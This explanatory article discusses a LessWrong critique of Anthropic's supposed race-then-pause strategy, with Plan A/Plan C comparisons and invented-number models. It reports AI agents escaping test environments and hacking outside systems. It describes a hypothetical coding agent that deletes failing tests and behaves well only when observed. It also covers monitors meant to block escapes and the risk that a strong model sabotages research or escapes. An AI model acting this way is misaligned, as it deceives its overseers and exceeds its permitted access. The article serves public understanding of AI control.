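# The LessWrong critique that Anthropic races to the strongest AI it can control, then pauses to spend its lead

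## What does the post claim?

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) is a long critical post on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have argued about the dangers of advanced AI since 2009. The writer, who uses the name CA23, infers a plan from the conduct of the AI company Anthropic and calls the plan "deeply flawed". In CA23's reading, Anthropic means to "race as fast as possible to the most capable AI" that it believes it can control, then pause and "burn its lead on alignment research". After that, it would "finish the intelligence explosion" and "gamble on a pivotal act", a single decisive step, taken with very powerful AI, that keeps anyone else from causing an AI catastrophe.

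Anthropic makes the Claude family of AI models. Former researchers at OpenAI, now its main rival, founded it in 2021 as a company that would put safety first. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business that also commits itself to a public purpose, and its shares began trading on the stock market in November 2026. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, chief executive Dario Amodei describes the company's course as a "middle way" between leaving AI unbuilt and building it recklessly fast, and hopes for a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. CA23 describes the company much more starkly.

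In CA23's account, the race ends at a level of capability rather than on a date. CA23 calls this level "max-controllable AI", the strongest system that a developer can still keep from doing serious harm. Nobody can measure this level directly, so it matters that the thesis has Anthropic stop at the most capable AI "it thinks it can control". If Anthropic misjudges the level, it either stops too early, with a weaker research tool than it could have had, or too late, after building something it cannot safely keep.

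The pause ends when competitors are about to catch up, so its length depends on rivals and not on how hard the research is. In the final stage, AI systems keep building stronger AI systems, and Anthropic acts using the result. CA23 calls this a "gamble", which is an unfriendly word for it. A supporter of the plan might say that Anthropic would be acting once the odds were as good as they were going to get.

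CA23 calls this a "revealed strategy", after the economists' idea of revealed preference, which holds that what shoppers buy is better evidence of what they want than what they tell an interviewer. The method suits the race best, since Anthropic already trains and releases models, more or less in public view. It suits the long pause and the gamble less well because neither has happened. Anyone who ascribes them to the company has to argue from its statements and smaller decisions, or from what a company in its position would sensibly do. The thesis also both describes Anthropic's plan and judges it, and a reader could accept only one of these parts. They could agree that this is Anthropic's plan and think it the best one available, or think the plan terrible and doubt that Anthropic has it.

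### The ideas behind the claim

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Anthropic describes its alignment work as finding ways to keep future models helpful, honest and harmless. If an engineer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs by itself, to repair software that fails its tests, an aligned agent repairs the software, while a misaligned one might delete the failing tests and report that everything passes. Worse, an agent could repair the software whenever it detects an observer and delete the tests otherwise, so it would look exactly like an aligned agent while someone was watching.

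Control is a weaker requirement than alignment. A developer controls a system if it can keep the system from doing serious harm even when the system is not aligned. For example, the developer could run the same coding agent on a machine without an internet connection, have a second model read every command, and let a person approve each change. The agent might still try to delete the tests, but these safeguards would stop it.

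Barriers of this kind can fail. In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) recounts how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and reached another organisation's live systems. McKee's definition of control is about people instead of barriers. Somebody has to be able to notice that something is badly wrong, object to the decision, halt the system and undo what it did, and must stand to lose something by staying silent. By that standard, a company could have excellent barriers and still lack control if nobody inside it could say no. "Control" in CA23's thesis is easiest to read in the narrower, technical sense, but the pause also depends on control in McKee's sense, because somebody at Anthropic has to be able to order the pause.

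The plan depends on the difference between alignment and control. At the end of the race, Anthropic would have a system that it could control but had no good reason to trust. It would spend the pause trying to make sure it could trust the next system, presumably with the controlled one doing much of the research.

The time for the pause comes out of the company's lead, which is how long a rival would need to match its current capability. If Anthropic finishes a model in early January and its nearest competitor will have an equal one in mid-March, the lead is about ten weeks. In the Axios report *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

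To burn a lead is to stop capability work and spend those weeks on alignment research. CA23 did not invent the phrase or the plan. A month earlier, the blogger Scott Alexander had defended a version of it on the same forum in *Against SURA* (2026), which opposes a policy he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Alexander prefers a worldwide pause, hopefully lasting decades. If nobody can get one, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their joint lead over everyone else allows, then release a hopefully aligned superintelligence just before the others would overtake them. The pause might last six months if one such company is that far ahead, or two months if two of them share a lead of that length. He thinks they should wait until late in the race to pause, because they can then do the research with AI that is on the brink of superintelligence.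 Alexander calls this a dangerous plan and a fallback.

The plan CA23 criticizes partly overlaps with one recommended by Alexander, a well-known writer on the same forum. In Alexander's plan, companies coordinate with each other, and they turn to the plan because a global pause has failed. CA23 describes a single company that chooses to race and then pauses on its own.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. Amodei writes in his September essay that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build its own next generation. RSI comes in degrees, as Amodei explains in a later passage that Eli Lifland quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). At the mild end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data, or to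 make the arithmetic on their chips more efficient. At the far end, each model would build its successor with no human taking part in the work or understanding it. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and writes that AI cannot do it yet but may be able to soon.

An intelligence explosion might follow, meaning a very rapid rise in capability that feeds on itself. The mathematician I. J. Good coined the phrase in the 1960s. In a hypothetical example, the current generation of AI takes six months to build the next, and each new generation takes half as long as the one before. The sixth generation then takes less than a week, and the total time never exceeds a year, however many generations follow. Actual development would be less regular, since a faster researcher does not speed up chip supply or long experiments.

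The same invented numbers show why a lead of a few weeks could matter so much. If a rival follows the same path one month behind, it is five-sixths of the way to its first new generation when the leader finishes that generation, but it has finished only three generations when the leader finishes its sixth. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) also describes the process as a series of successive Claudes, and assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations would follow once self-improvement takes off. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses milestones instead. The first is an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which automates AI research completely, and a later one is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

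CA23 writes that Anthropic would "finish" the explosion after its pause, which implies that the pause would come partway through. By then, AI would already be doing much of the work of improving AI, both at Anthropic and at its competitors.

### How the post is built

The first part of CA23 describes the strategy and gives six arguments in its favour. One is that lasting safety from extinction-level risks is very hard to reach, and there are few other fully worked-out plans for reaching it. Another is that the strategy might be the best one if the risk of misalignment is negligible. CA23 also suggests that people today are not especially moral, which could plausibly explain why Anthropic would want to gather power.

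The other three are about Anthropic's record. CA23 considers Anthropic's models "obviously less prosaically misaligned than OpenAI's", where prosaic misalignment means the ordinary bad behaviour visible in current systems, such as deceiving a user or pursuing a task recklessly. CA23 adds that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably caused some competitors to adopt better safety practices. These points may all be true, but they support having a careful company near the front of the industry whether or not it intends to pause late or attempt a pivotal act.

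CA23 then divides the criticism into object-level and meta-level. In the forum's jargon, an object-level argument is about the thing itself, here whether the plan would work, and a meta-level argument is about the reasoning or decision-making behind it. Saying that a bridge will not carry the load is an object-level criticism, while saying that the builder inspected its own work is a meta-level one.

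CA23's object-level critique begins with the pause. It first objects that, on present evidence, Anthropic will not have much of a lead to use when the time comes, and puts the figure at under one month. The size of the lead matters because a company with only three weeks would have no room to misjudge the point of maximum control by a few weeks, or to try a line of research that fails, as it could with two years. The post closes with advice for Anthropic and its employees.

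LessWrong estimates that CA23's post takes 38 minutes to read. By 30 November, a day after it went up, the post had 111 points and six comments. Points on LessWrong are weighted votes, with established members' votes counting for more, so 111 points does not mean 111 approving readers. Alexander's post, which is about as long, has 515 points and 237 comments, but it has been up longer. CA23's post had a respectable first day, but six comments are too few to show whether its readers were persuaded.

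The byline gives only the username CA23, with no position or record that would make the post more or less credible. Its case therefore has to rest on its arguments and on evidence that others can check.

### What came before the post and what came after

LessWrong users had already accused Anthropic of not acting in line with its words. On 28 September, a couple of weeks after Amodei's first essay, rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, complained that the companies had agreed that the pace should slow and had then released several more models that beat their own previous results. rahulxyz advised readers to ignore whatever AI companies say about risk. On 19 November, So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, argued that the company does not behave sensibly even when judged by its own leaders' worldview. So8res leaves open whether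 it can be right to build a dangerous technology because one expects to do it more safely than competitors, but insists that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

rahulxyz and So8res point to a gap between Anthropic's words and deeds. CA23 instead assumes that the deeds make sense, works out what plan would explain them, and criticizes that plan. This approach is more generous but also riskier, because a company's actions can be a mix of compromises with no single plan behind them.

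LessWrong dates CA23's post 29 November 2026. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out the next day. The essay is dated only to the month, but Lotz reported it on Monday 30 November as that day's news, and Lifland wrote on 1 December that it had appeared "yesterday". The post is therefore not a reply to the essay, although readers could easily mistake it for one because the two cover much of the same ground.

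The order matters because Amodei's second essay contained two announcements that came too late for CA23's post to address. The first was that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. Lotz reports that the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had forced it. Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic, after training any model that advances the frontier, will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Both announcements bear directly on whether the company is racing "as fast as possible", so anyone weighing the post's argument now has to take them into account.

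There is also no sign that Amodei was answering CA23 when he denied in his essay that the "Race to the Top" means hurrying to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. The essay appeared only a day after the post, as the announced sequel to one from September, and by then he had months of similar criticism to respond to.

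## Is this what Anthropic is doing?

A person's conduct is evidence of their plan if they had a real choice and a different plan would have led to a different choice. A shopper who passes over cheap eggs and pays double for free-range ones probably cares about hens. If the shop stocks only one kind of egg, the purchase shows only that the shopper wanted eggs. Anthropic's plan is hard to infer from its conduct because outsiders often cannot tell how free a choice the company had, and most of what it does would also make sense for companies with quite different plans.

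CA23's plan is one explanation of the record. Another is Amodei's own, the Race to the Top, in which Anthropic stays near the front to raise the whole industry's safety standards. A third is that Anthropic competes like any other business and takes care when something goes wrong. The business analyst Ben Thompson gives a version of this commercial explanation in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), arguing that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favour its business aggressively.

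Some invented numbers show how evidence should change a reader's confidence in these three explanations. Suppose the reader starts by giving each a one-in-three chance, and Anthropic then releases a record-breaking model. All three explanations made that about 95% likely, so the reader should still give each one a third. Next, Anthropic delays a model although nothing has gone wrong. If that was 60% likely under the Race to the Top and 20% likely under each of the others, the reader should now put the Race to the Top at 60% and the others at 20% each. People who disagree about Anthropic mostly disagree about how likely each explanation makes such events, and nobody can look those likelihoods up.

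Another problem with CA23's plan is that its most distinctive step, the pause, comes late. Until then, a company that intends to pause hires, buys chips, trains models and sells them, just like a company that never will. Years of racing therefore cannot show whether Anthropic intends to pause.

### What Amodei says the strategy is

In his second essay, Amodei describes how one careful company could lower the risk from everybody's AI. It publishes safety techniques that others can adopt and detailed risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. Its responsible practices also attract the best staff, so competitors who want those people have to match the practices. His main example is recruitment. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain why to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always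 become much more interested in the practice.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries a little that it could mislead competitors about how much the practice matters. Candidates who want to look like a good cultural fit have a reason to praise the practice whether or not they care about it.

Amodei's denial that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI" does not rule out CA23's first stage. He is explaining what he means by a phrase, and Anthropic could be doing what the phrase means and rushing as well. In the same essay he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is a reason to hurry, at least relative to some countries.

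Even sympathetic readers can miss the distinction. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted an extract from the essay on LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter called RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic, saying it aims to develop AI safely "before someone else can do it unsafely". He attributes this aim to the essay, but Amodei says there that his strategy means something else.

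Amodei concedes part of the critics' case. He sees "a real tension" in the strategy, because the leading company can pull others upward with more force, but being ahead also speeds up the field. He and CA23 therefore agree that Anthropic wants to be in front and that this has at least one drawback, but they disagree about what the lead is for. In CA23's account, Anthropic saves its lead and spends it near the end. Amodei says Anthropic uses its position all the time as an example to others, and has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" along the way.

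Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic races to superintelligence so that it can also run a "race to the top" on safety, and that its competitors feel pushed to join both races. If the best safety practices Anthropic can demonstrate would be enough to make superintelligence safe, spreading them could be worth some acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks they are "woefully inadequate", in which case the industry reaches dangerous systems sooner and is still not ready for them.

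Mowshowitz adds that a company can race to the top from second place. Amodei accepts this in a footnote, though he thinks the effect is weaker. If second place works nearly as well, Anthropic could slow down a good deal and keep most of the benefit. Amodei's case for leading depends on the difference being large, and recruitment stories don't show how large it is. Mowshowitz overstates when he writes that Amodei "admits" to racing to superintelligence, since Amodei admits only that leading accelerates the field.

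### The exchange with Nathan Calvin

Amodei had already defended the strategy in October, in a long public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin had listed nine recent things about Anthropic that sat badly with its call for a slower pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets out the list. Four of the items are about speed:

- a team designing the company's own chips
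- deals for $500 billion of computing power
- Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks
- massive internal spending of computing power on faster AI research

The other points are about restraint and politics. Calvin brought up Anthropic's decision to drop a pledge to pause, reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. He also criticized a newer, weaker compliance framework that has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. He then cited a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, attributing incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Last, he cited the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

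According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answered that the four items about speed were ordinary business and came before the call to slow down. He defended the policy change and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better, and took responsibility for them. The comment about second place deserved a fuller answer, since it contradicts the footnote Amodei published a month later.

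Amodei also offered nine items of his own, arguing that all were good for safety and costly to Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, singled out two as news: Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. The rest included support for the California AI safety law SB 53, strict filters against biological weapons work, a clash with the US Department of War, and a contribution of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

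It's a decent list, and Mowshowitz agrees that the items on it required substantial sacrifices, but also thinks that in several cases Anthropic was forced to act as it did by other legitimate considerations, some of them invisible to the public. If so, we can't infer Anthropic's preferences from those cases, because it had no real alternative.

Amodei's list is also limited as an answer to CA23, who was not yet part of the argument. It is good evidence against the idea that Anthropic only wants profit, but weak evidence about whether Anthropic is racing. Nearly everything on the list loses Anthropic money or political goodwill, but none of it obviously slows research on the next model, except that lost revenue means fewer chips. A company could turn away customers, filter dangerous questions and give away stock while still racing as fast as it can towards the most capable AI it can control.

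### Is it racing?

Anthropic released stronger models at short intervals during 2026. Claude Fable 5 was out by 12 June, when a podcast on Thompson's site discussed its guardrails. Claude Opus 5.5 was out by late September, when rahulxyz linked to it in the complaint about new releases.

The research behind the releases sped up too. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review its internal data and interview its staff. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of this speedup to help from AI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged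 into its codebase as of May.

A company will speed up when its engineers get much better tools, even if nobody decides that it should, so the doubled pace is weaker evidence of intent than it seems. Calvin's point about computing power is stronger, because somebody at Anthropic had to choose to use that much of it for faster AI research when customers would have paid for it.

So Anthropic is racing, in the sense that it competes hard for first place and puts a lot of resources into going faster. CA23's "as fast as possible" is a stronger claim. Evidence against it has to come from delays to research or to the training of new models. Anthropic's four-month delay in releasing Mythos isn't enough, because a company can withhold a model from customers while its own researchers use it every day. A company following CA23's plan might even prefer to do this.

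### Has it started to pause?

One such delay followed two incidents that Anthropic reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported at the start of September that Anthropic had then paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. The company found that Mythos 5 still believed it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. It blamed part of the problem on its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Its fixes included a system that monitors a model's actions and blocks apparent attempts to escape a test.

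OpenAI did much the same. It paused some training for two weeks in August after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, OpenAI announced it was pausing some work only days after Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not require a pause if Anthropic followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic did not look eager to stop, whether its own pause was already under way by then or started soon afterwards.

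CA23's theory is about Anthropic in particular, so anything OpenAI also does is poor evidence for it. Each company had an accident, stopped some of its training and made repairs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". In contrast, a company that paused to spend its lead would have planned the pause in advance and would start it while everything seemed to be working.

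The pretraining delay comes closer, since no incident had forced it. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei explains that Anthropic moved the start from November to January because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment projects from the teams that advance the frontier, which work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). This looks a little like burning a lead, since Anthropic was giving up some capability work and doing more alignment research. None of this was public when CA23 posted.

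Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", given how close together the American companies are. The AI Futures Project put the same delay into its forecasting model, and Lifland reports that it pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both assessments can be right, because only one model's training will start six weeks late. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the run in January can presumably use whatever they find. Lifland's estimate is for a delay in which research continues, so moving 100 people off capability work may have used up more of Anthropic's lead than the late start did.

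Some of StanislavKrym's commenters wondered whether the delay was real. Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation and be using its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the company used such a public statement as cover for racing ahead. RogerDearnaley took the delay seriously but said that safety problems had forced OpenAI to slow down by about as much that autumn. If that's right, the delay was real but hardly reduced Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

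Also on 30 November, news emerged that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Like the Mythos delay, this mainly hurts customers and revenue.

The smallest of the new measures, the 14-day wait, may be the most informative, because it restricts what Anthropic does with its own models. After the company finishes a model that advances the frontier, its staff must wait 14 days before using it to help build its successor. During that time they can test the new model and continue capability research with older ones.

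A fixed wait matters more as development gets faster. Waiting 14 days adds about 8% to the time for a generation that takes six months to build, but would triple the time for one that took a week. If each generation of models built the next, a 14-day wait between generations would allow at most 26 generations in a year, however quickly the models worked. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the whole industry would cut that to between four and six.

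Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He estimates that the longer wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic's version covers only models that advance the frontier, so the delay depends a good deal on who decides which models qualify.

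Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of how much pressure Anthropic is under from investors and competitors. That may be so, but a company with no investors might choose the same gap. Waiting 90 days does little harm to a company's competitive position if every rival has to wait too, but a lot if no one else does. Amodei said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

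All this counts somewhat against CA23's reading but doesn't refute it. Anthropic has given up some time without an accident forcing it to, which makes a later, longer pause slightly more believable. But it is giving up that time now, in small amounts, while the company CA23 describes would save its lead for the end. CA23 could reply that the small delays are practice. Lifland also sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice for slowing down.

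### Is there any evidence for the gamble?

Nothing Anthropic has done suggests that it plans to carry out the final stage, but there could hardly be such evidence yet, because nobody has an AI that could carry out a pivotal act. The only other evidence is what the company says, and most of that suggests it has no such plan.

Lifland quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that full recursive self-improvement would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company". It is hard to see how Anthropic could "finish the intelligence explosion" while keeping to that, unless people stayed involved throughout and the explosion went more slowly. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude also lists an illegitimate seizure of global power with AI among the most catastrophic outcomes, and includes Anthropic among the groups that might attempt one. But a defender of a pivotal act could argue that the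 act would be legitimate, so the constitution doesn't quite rule it out.

Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first gives CA23 some support. Anyone who holds that view needs some idea of how to stop them, and a pivotal act would be one. But Amodei offers a different idea in the same essay, which is to restrict exports to China while seeking an agreement with it on AI safety. CA23 may still be right about where Anthropic's position logically leads, but that would be an argument about what the company will be driven to do. It wouldn't show that Anthropic is already following that strategy.

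It would also be hard to test. Another of StanislavKrym's commenters, Afterimage, doubts that Amodei would fake a pause now, because he would lose trust for very little gain, but makes an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. On that view, Anthropic would behave well until those months whatever it intended, so its good behaviour before then can't show what it intends.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

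The three explanations differ most about situations that Anthropic has not yet faced.

| Situation | CA23's plan | Race to the Top | Competition with case-by-case caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead grows to several months and nothing has gone wrong | Anthropic keeps going and saves the lead | It spends some of the lead on safeguards that rivals could copy | It keeps going and sells more |
| A rival overtakes it | It has to catch up, because without a lead there is no pause | It can go on setting an example, with less influence | It catches up where that pays |
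| Its best model is close to the limit of what it can control | It halts capability work and moves most researchers to alignment | It holds the model back in public and presses others to do the same | It carries on until an accident, a customer or a regulator stops it |
| It has to decide when to end a pause | It resumes just before rivals catch up | It resumes when it has met a safety standard | It resumes when waiting costs too much |

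Anthropic has partly faced the last of these. According to Reuters, Amodei said that the company will extend the pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. The stated condition for resuming is therefore a safety and security standard, regardless of where rivals stand. One would expect this from the Race to the Top. But it is only a promise so far, and Anthropic will judge whether it has met the standard.

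CA23's plan would need preparation. Alexander, whose fallback plan is similar, wants people to make sure in advance that the careful companies have good alignment teams and will use up their lead when the time comes. Anthropic has just expanded its alignment work, but its public position on pausing alone has been discouraging. In June, according to The Next Web, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going. That objection applies less to a pause that ends before the others catch up, but the company would still give up most of its lead.

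The commercial explanation is the hardest to rule out, because caution has not obviously hurt Anthropic's business. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for an industry slowdown in June, only days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Ortutay reports that the sale in November raised $81 billion, the most on record, and that the shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. One day's trading in a newly listed company proves little about why investors bought, but the rise made Anthropic's shareholders richer, which makes it harder to call the delay a sacrifice.

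Sincerity doesn't settle the question either. White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, quotes an analysis according to which Anthropic's safety justifications work because the company believes them. People who think the world is safer with them in front will find that what is good for the business is usually good for the world too. Their conduct would look the same whether they cared more about the business or the world, until the interests of the two conflicted.

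The pretraining delay and the 14-day wait are the best evidence on that so far, because they slow development itself and no recent accident forced them. They support the Race to the Top somewhat more than either CA23's plan or plain competition. But both are small, and Anthropic chose their size. January will provide a slightly better test. If Anthropic extends the delay while OpenAI or Google is visibly gaining on it, both the commercial explanation and the idea that the company is saving its lead for later will look much weaker. If Anthropic starts pretraining on schedule, that will be consistent with all three explanations.

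## How is the plan meant to work, and what is the case for it?

Nearly everyone in this argument thinks alignment research is urgent. The plan CA23 describes still leaves most of it until the last part of the race, because better AI could make the research go much faster. A careful company might instead stop now, while its models are weaker and a mistake with them would do less harm.

### Plan A and Plan C

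Alexander's fallback plan resembles the one CA23 attacks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, explains that Alexander calls any plan that works towards a global pause in AI development "Plan A" and all other plans "Plan C".

Alexander was simplifying a longer list from *AI 2040*, a ninety-page scenario that Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, released in July 2026. The group recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen. In the scenario, the United States and China declare their AI chips in 2029, inspect each other's data centers and halt all new training. Research restarts a year later under shared rules, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The plan does not require either country to trust the other. Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, lists the steps: take joint control of the supply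 of new chips, locate every existing chip, and move all of them into data centers that both sides can audit.

*AI 2040* also sketches what else the United States might do. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) collects the scores Lifland gave each plan. Lifland warns that he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. In the table, takeoff is the time between an AI that can automate coding and one that could take over from humanity. The last column shows the range of odds given by five of the scenario's authors.

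| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and spend the wider lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: buy time with domestic regulation and export controls | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company burns some of its lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
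| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Alexander's Plan A covers the first row and an indefinite halt, which Lifland did not score. Plan C covers the other four rows.

The figures help explain why someone who prefers Plan A would spend so much effort on Plan C. Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, so a large share of the futures that go well would come through Plan C. Multiplying the midpoint of each plan's range of odds by its chance of a great future gives about 4 percentage points for Plan A and about 14 for the other four plans together. This calculation is crude because it mixes five people's odds with one person's scores, but the gap is wide enough to remain even if the estimates are off by a good deal.

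It doesn't follow that people should work on burning the lead. On the same figures, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to the narrow Plan C adds one point to the chance of a great future, while moving them to Plan A adds about three. Working on Plan C therefore does more good only if Plan A is more than about three times as hard to bring about, and people who accept every number in the table could still disagree about that.

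Alexander also has in mind a version of Plan C that is much better than the average of those four rows. It is the joint pause, late in the race, that he defended in *Against SURA*. Vitalik (2026) explains in *Contra Scott on SURA* that before such a pause, the companies that take alignment seriously must race and widen their lead over the others as far as they can. If there is only one such company, it has nobody to agree a pause with, and the plan looks very much like CA23's.

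Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the racing. He thinks that Alexander's careful plan amounts in practice to the same argument as the chest-beating nationalism of some American technologists: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should hurry. He uses an old distinction of Alexander's against him, that logical argument is an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for anyone. Racing looks more like violence, because a reckless company can also believe that it is the careful one, and buying more chips will speed it up just as much.

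Alexander replied that he would still much prefer a mutual pause (quoted in Pace 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). He accepts some risk that the careful companies will fail to arrange even a pause among themselves. CA23's version needs no agreement, which removes that risk but leaves everything to one company's judgement.

### Why wait?

If a company with a three-month lead pauses for three months while its rivals keep working, they catch up, and it has no lead left for a second pause. It therefore wants to pause when its researchers will learn the most.

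One argument for pausing at the end of the race is that a stronger model could do more of the research. Current models can write the code for an experiment and help analyse the results. A model just short of superintelligence might also choose which experiments to run, supervise thousands of them at once and see patterns that no person would notice. It would also be a better model to study, because a method that works on it has a better chance of working on its superintelligent successor. A method that catches a 2026 model deceiving its users might fail on a much stronger one.

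The same abilities also make the model more dangerous to use. To do much alignment research, it needs access to code, computing power and other models, perhaps including the one that will replace it. If it is misaligned, it could plant errors in the research or try to escape, and it would be better at both than any earlier model. CA23's "max-controllable AI" is supposed to be the model that provides the most help a developer can still use safely.

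But an early pause could do more than make time for research. Lifland and his colleagues want AI research and development to stop as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and the two countries then to negotiate a slowdown. They would have development resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a version for a single company. The company stops training, moves its capability staff to alignment and product work, and starts again if nobody follows its example. If its rivals do stop, it keeps all of its lead.

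A late pause could also be a joint one. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post about international coordination, mentions that countries could cooperate later, when smarter AIs can help with safety research. Everything above about the value of better research assistants would also apply to a late global pause, which could last much longer than three months.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company has a three-month lead and will spend all of it on alignment research. It can pause early, when AI multiplies its researchers' output by 1.5, or late, when AI multiplies it by 6. The early pause yields as much research as the team would do in 4.5 months without AI. The late pause yields 18 months' worth, four times as much. These numbers and the ones that follow are made up.

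If there were a 10% risk that the company would lose control of its model during the late pause, the expected research would fall from 18 units to 16.2. If research were all that mattered, the company should still wait unless the risk passed 75%. But research is the wrong measure, because a company that loses control of a nearly superintelligent model may lose far more than three months' work.

It makes more sense to count the chance that things end well. Say that 4.5 units of research give the next system a 40% chance of being safe, and that 18 units give it a 50% chance. The difference is only ten points because researchers tend to find the easier results first. The late pause now looks like this:

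| Added risk of losing control during the late pause | Chance of success, early pause | Chance of success, late pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 50% |
| 10% | 40% | 45% |
| 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 30% | 40% | 35% |

The two pauses are equally good at an added risk of 20%, and above that the company should have stopped early. In general, if E is the chance of success after an early pause and L is the chance after a late pause in which control holds, waiting is better when the added risk is below 1 − E/L. This threshold depends heavily on how much the extra research achieves. If 18 units raised the chance of success only to 44%, waiting would be worse at an added risk of just over 9%.

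People can disagree about which risks a late pause adds. A company that pauses early and then continues will eventually build the same dangerous model and could lose control of it then, so only the extra danger of putting the model to work for three months counts against pausing late. Someone who favours a late pause could argue that this danger is small, since the model would be watched more closely during a pause than in ordinary use.

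But monitoring the model more closely would also slow the research. If a person has to approve every experiment, the model can work only as fast as that person can review them, and the multiplier might fall from 6 to 2. To restore it to 6, the company would have to let the model do more without approval, which would raise the risk again. Anyone who assumes both a large multiplier and a small risk therefore needs to explain how the company would achieve both.

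### A plan when there are few others

CA23's first argument for the strategy is that it is "one of the very few fully-laid-out plans" for reaching lasting safety from extinction-level risks.

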